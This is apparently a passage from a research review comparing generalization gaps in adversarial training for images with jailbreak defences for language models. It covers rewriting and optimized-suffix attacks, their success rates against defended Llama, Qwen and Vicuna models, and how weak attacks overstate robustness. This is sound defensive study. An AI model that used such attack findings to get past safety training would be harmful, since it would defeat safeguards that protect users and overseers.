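Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models with their own attack code. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama and 44% for Qwen, compared with the 36% and 18% that Hu and colleagues reported. Most of the difference came from a stronger version of the rewriting attack, which succeeded on 38% and 35% of requests, up from 8% and 0%. As with images, testing with a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

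In each round, their own method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), attacks the current model and trains it to respond to the attacked prompt as a frozen copy of itself responds to the plain request. They counted how many of their 100 HarmBench training requests the attacks still succeeded on at each round, and they tested the model from most rounds on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Comparing the two counts gives a rough estimate of the gap.

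| Model | Training requests broken (%) | New requests broken (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ASD round 1 | 97 | 93 | −4 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 3 | 19 | 34 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 5 | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 9 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD round 1 | 98 | 90 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, round 3 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 49 | 44 | −5 |

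These gaps are far smaller than the 50-point gap from plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The DAT model has no gap on this measure, because the attacks break its training requests as often as new ones. Its main problem is robust training error. A gap appears for one attack, the optimized suffix, which never succeeded on the model's training requests but broke 6% of the new ones.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the two counts as the same measure. The training and test requests come from different benchmarks, which may not be equally hard. The attacks on Llama also sampled the plain request 256 times for training requests but 1,000 times for test requests. At round 9, repeated sampling alone broke 10 of the 14 new requests, so part of the 12-point gap probably comes from the larger number of attempts. It would be cleaner to split one benchmark at random and attack both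 halves with equal effort.

There is also a hint of robust overfitting on Llama. The attacks succeeded on 8% of new requests at round 7, 14% at round 9 and 16% at round 10, while they succeeded on almost none of the training requests. The rise from round 7 to round 10 is eight requests in one training run, so it could be chance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues present round 7 as their result because it had the lowest attack success rate on the test requests. Choosing a checkpoint this way probably understates the attack success rate more with 100 test requests than with the 10,000 test images that Rice and colleagues used.

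### Longer suffixes than in training

Fu and colleagues asked whether training on short suffixes protects a model against long ones. They analysed a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from $N$ examples in its prompt, with an attacker who adds perturbed examples at the end. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the test uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the robust risk is at most of order

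$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the examples. Doubling the length in training therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the test.

Fu and colleagues call this a robust generalization bound, but it describes a change of attack, not the gap defined for images. The theorem's training loss is an average over all possible tasks, so there is no finite sample to overfit. The bound is also too loose to be useful except for the trend it predicts. Its full version is always at least four times the error of a model that predicts zero for every input.

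One study trained five language models on optimized adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked each with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Under the attack used in training, the success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the suffix lengths in training and testing. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% at every test length.

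For four other suffix attacks, the success rate followed the ratio on some models but not others, partly because training had already cut some of those rates to almost zero. Against an attack that rewrites the whole request, training lowered the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and training on longer suffixes did not lower it further.

Fu and Wang extended the theory to continuous adversarial training. Their bound on the risk under input attacks falls as the embedding radius in training grows, and they take this to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on tokens. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, so they added a penalty on the spread of these values. On Vicuna-7B, the win rate in a helpfulness test rose from 37% to 65%, while the success rate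 of optimized suffixes rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the gain in helpfulness. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold made little consistent difference.

### Attacks that training did not include

Some defences resist attacks without being trained on any. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, about the same as when its training data also included two kinds of attack. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used latent adversarial training on fewer than 100 statements about personality traits and no harmful requests. They report success rates comparable to those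 of methods trained on more than 150,000 examples, and better results on unseen attacks.

Both results seem to conflict with the idea that robustness needs a large sample of harmful prompts. This may be because a pretrained model can already recognise most harmful requests, so the defence only has to make it act on that recognition under attack. An image classifier trained from scratch also has to learn the classes.

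*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training against token changes did not reliably help against inserted content, and that training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used for testing. Fixed attack templates succeeded on 12% of held-out requests against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, but an attacker trained against that model succeeded on 94%. Against one defence for Qwen3-8B, the templates had a success rate of 18% and the trained attacker 30%, while activation consistency training held both rates at zero.

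### Classes seen and unseen by a vision-language model

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't trained to label. Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words with learned vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning learns those vectors on attacked images.

In *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), Chen, Zhuang and colleagues tuned prompts on some of the classes in a data set and tested them on the others. On Caltech101, the robust test loss stayed stable for the seen classes but rose for the unseen ones as training went on. They call this robust generalization overfitting. In ordinary robust overfitting, the test loss rises on the training classes themselves.

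The table shows average robust accuracy over 11 data sets under PGD with a radius of 4/255. TeCoA is a CLIP model with robust fine-tuning and no prompt tuning, APT is standard adversarial prompt tuning, and ADAPT is the new method.

| Method | Seen classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 14.62 | 16.14 |
| APT | 27.40 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 27.48 | 15.65 |

APT is 13 points more robust than TeCoA on seen classes but 5 points less robust on unseen ones. ADAPT recovers most of that loss but is still slightly less robust than TeCoA on unseen classes.

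The paper attributes the gap to the prompts learning shortcuts, features that separate the seen classes under attack but don't help distinguish other classes. ADAPT trains a second set of prompts to pick up these shortcuts and pushes the main prompt away from them. The paper's theorem guarantees low error on unseen classes if the main prompt stays close to the original text and overlaps little with the shortcuts. But the theorem assumes that an image's features still give the right class by a safe margin once the shortcut part is removed, so it doesn't cover attacks that damage the remaining features.

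As with new wordings, unseen classes are a change of distribution, so these figures do not measure the gap defined for images.

### Which image findings have researchers tested on text?

Researchers have tested two of the main findings directly on language models. Training on generated examples lowers robust test error on text, as it does on images, at least against attacks that resemble those examples. Weak attacks understate the error, by as much as 35 points for the rewriting attack in the retest of the DAT models.

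The only evidence of robust overfitting is the hint in the later ASD rounds. None of these studies tracks robust error throughout training on both the training requests and held-out requests from the same source, which is how the effect was found on CIFAR-10. They also can't show whether larger models have smaller gaps, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B differ in much more than size. They don't test weight perturbation or a majority vote of models trained on different samples of requests. The decision to refuse is binary, like the labels in the voting theorems, so a vote on it should be easy to set up.
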